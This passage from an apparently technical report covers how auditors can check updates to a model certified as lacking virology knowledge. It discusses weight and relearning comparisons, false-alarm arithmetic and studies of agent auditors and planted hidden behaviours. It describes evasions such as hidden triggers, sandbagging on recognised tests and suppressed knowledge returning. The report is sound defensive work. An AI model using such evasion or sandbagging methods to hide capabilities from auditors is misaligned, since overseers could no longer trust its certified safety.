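The evidence for this set of four tests is strongest for triggers, recognised tests and careless relearning, where the experiments involved real abilities or removed knowledge. For changes that leave no trace on ordinary text, or that weight comparison misses, the set's coverage of virology is inferred from experiments on whales and insults. The similarity-score and served-file rows also rest mainly on inference, though the served-file inference is strong if the certificate covers everything the service loads. None of these studies ran all four tests on the same model.

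Weight comparison may still give a warning when its list of words is useless. One of the evasions that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested made the weight difference large in every direction, and the other left whole groups of weights unchanged. An auditor could look for both patterns, though the second can also occur innocently, because developers sometimes train only part of a model.

### What remains without the weights

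An auditor who can only send queries can run few or none of these tests. Even Kocher and colleagues' output comparison depends on token scores that many services hide. The auditor can still measure traffic disagreement, run benchmarks and read the answers for differences. Kempf and colleagues recommend the last of these to external testers but note that it finds only differences that appear in a model's outputs.

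This auditor should catch careless relearning and many substitutions of the served model. It would probably miss a capability hidden behind a trigger, and whether it caught underperformance would depend on how well it disguised the questions. The auditor could report that it found no open sign of virology knowledge, but shouldn't renew the certificate on that basis.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) is about companies that build on hosted models whose providers change them without announcing a new version. It proposes written rules for what the model may do, tests grouped by type of risk, and a checkpoint where the company can block any update that falls short. In exploratory trials on several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks found problems that overall scores missed.

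### Why adding tests is not enough

Suppose two tests each miss 30% of harmful updates. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the same trait defeats both tests, they jointly miss 30%, and the second test has added nothing. For cases in between,

joint miss rate = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each test and r is the correlation between their failures. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the two tests jointly miss 19.5%.

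Some pairs of tests share a weakness. Output and activation comparison both look for traces on ordinary text, so an update that leaves none can pass both. Traffic samples and benchmarks both fail when none of their inputs contains the trigger. A dishonest developer who knows which tests to expect can also look for a trait that lets an update pass all of them, in which case average miss rates understate the risk.

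Extra tests also raise more false alarms. If five independent tests each flag 5% of harmless updates, together they flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To bring the total down to 5%, each test could flag only about 1%, and thresholds that strict would let more harmful updates through. They would also need more data to calibrate. A new harmless update has a one in 20 chance of looking more unusual than all of 19 fully assessed harmless updates, and reducing that chance to one in 100 takes 99 of them.

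The auditor could instead reject an update only when at least two of the five tests raise an alarm, which would happen to about 2% of harmless updates. But the set of four has only one test for each of these rows: recognised tests, similarity scores, swapped files and careless relearning. This rule would therefore approve updates in those rows.

### What happened when auditors combined tests

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of evidence about an update and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones. The harmful ones were hard to spot because each training example looked harmless on its own.

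The table shows what share of audits of harmful fine-tunes raised an alarm, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. With the tailored benchmark, the agent could adapt a set of harmful questions to what it had found in the training data.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of the model | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
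| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both versions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of all the training data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the two versions achieved almost nothing unless the agent also had the training data, which helped it work out what to ask. Other additions had mixed effects. The summary helped the agent find a fine-tune in which only 1% of the data was harmful, but it cut overall detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false alarm rate. Giving the agent more tools also led it to give some harmless updates high scores, which forced the alarm threshold up.

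The figures for low false-alarm rates are unstable because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models. The first two columns differ by only one false alarm. At an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the last three rows are nearly equal.

Repeating the audit helped more consistently. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each model, then had another agent read the reports and investigate further. With the training data and both versions of the model available, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%.

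Some of the false alarms had a basis, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but others did not. A harmless dataset about proteins and disease received high risk scores because the agent misclassified it as false medical information, and transcripts from a laboratory supplier might cause the same mistake. The agent was also looking for models that would comply with harmful requests, not models that had regained knowledge, so its detection rates may not apply to virology. Newer models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4.

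*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which generated many pieces of text for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adding instead a tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. On the hardest group of models to audit, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent less successful, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

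Agents often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. The virology auditor has an easier task because the certificate names the subject. Even so, the auditor should decide before each test what result counts as a failure. Otherwise, an ambiguous list of words could distract the auditor from a clear relearning result.

### When the certified version was flawed from the start

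All these comparisons use the certified version as their baseline. Petrowitsch et al. and Egler et al. both assume that the earlier model was harmless and look only for what fine-tuning added. If the certified version merely suppressed its virology knowledge, that assumption is false, and a tiny update can bring the knowledge back.

Comparing an update with the certified version can at best show that the update preserved the removal. To show that the knowledge was removed in the first place, the auditor needs a model that never had it.

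The auditor should therefore compare how fast the certified version and such a control relearn virology before using the certified version as a baseline. A full retest, again including a control, is needed when:

- the original certificate rests only on answers to questions;
- the certified version relearns virology faster than the control;
- the developer changes the underlying model or merges in another whose history the auditor doesn't know;
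- a new method recovers knowledge from models that passed the old tests;
- the update fails a comparison and further checks can't explain why.

Controls are expensive, but a developer could make them less so by planning for them before the original training. Xue and colleagues describe systems that divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the results. To delete something, the developer retrains only the model whose data contained it. If all the virology documents were in one part, the developer could produce a control in the same way.

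### Test questions, training data and failed tests

Zhou proposes a fixed set of test questions, which the developer reruns whenever the model, its instructions or its document collection changes. A fixed set makes versions easy to compare, but the developer may gradually learn its contents. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set. The virology auditor can keep the fresh questions secret and run both sets on the certified version to check that they are equally difficult.

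*RADE* also counts how often two consecutive versions handle a request differently, for example when one answers and the other declines. It treats such a change as a reason to inspect the request, not as a failure. This count misses updates that turn a wrong virology answer into a right one, so the auditor also has to grade the answers' content.

Even if the questions stay secret, repeated attempts can produce a lucky pass. If each harmful variant has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, a developer who submits ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Usama and Qadir advise naming all the candidates before training and dividing the permitted error rate among them. If the auditor reuses the same questions for later updates, the correction has to cover every possible sequence of approvals. Three candidates for each of four updates give 3⁴ =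 81 sequences, so replacing the questions is simpler.

The developer should also declare the training data and record its hash before training starts. The results from Egler and colleagues are a good reason to require this, but an update can be unsafe even if its training data looks harmless. The data in their hardest case had no visible sign of its purpose, and training on unrelated tasks can restore suppressed knowledge. A dishonest developer could also leave documents out of the declaration.

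The auditor and developer should agree in advance on what each failure triggers. For the virology model, the rules could be:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
| A hash does not match | The audit stops until the developer supplies the right file |
| The updated version scores or relearns well above the control | The auditor withholds approval and repeats the full virology assessment |
| The certified version also relearns faster than the control | The auditor withdraws the certificate and reassesses both versions |
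| Weight or output comparison finds virology words, but relearning looks normal | The auditor reads the training data and repeats the relearning test with new questions |
| The weight difference is unusually large or oddly placed | The developer explains how it made the update, and the auditor withholds approval if the explanation doesn't fit |
| Answers change outside the region the developer declared | The auditor inspects those answers and tests any affected subject |

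The auditor should test a resubmitted update on new questions. For each update, Balachandran's protocol produces a record that software can check, listing the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict and the results for each group of inputs. A similar record for all the tests would let a regulator confirm that the auditor followed the rules.

### Whether this costs less than certifying again

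Running so many tests may cost as much as a new certification. The relearning test needs much the same specialists, hazardous material and secure computers as a full assessment. Skilled labour is expensive too, and the auditors in the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues misjudged most of the models even with 48 person-hours for each.

However, the auditor can reuse much of the work. With three sets of training examples, the first relearning test takes nine runs, three each for the certified version, the updated version and the control. Each later update needs only three new runs, as long as the examples stay secret. Checking hashes and comparing weights require no hazardous material. The simpler agent audits that Egler and colleagues ran cost about $1 each, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tunes they examined.

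Suppose a full assessment costs R, the comparison costs c, and a share f of updates raise an alarm and need the full assessment anyway. The comparison saves money on average if c + fR is less than R, or equivalently if c is less than (1 − f)R. If 23% of updates raise an alarm, the comparison must cost less than 77% of a full assessment. The first comparison will cost more because the auditor also has to prepare the control. A developer who updates the customer-service assistant every month could save a lot, but one who updates it once a year should probably pay for the full assessment.

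Running the relearning test only when a less demanding test flags a problem would remove the main protection against underperformance on tests the model recognises, though it would save the auditor more work. A better compromise is to run the relearning test on some updates without announcing which ones. Because the auditor always compares the latest version with the certified one, a test in March could still catch knowledge that returned in January, but customers would have had access to it for two months.
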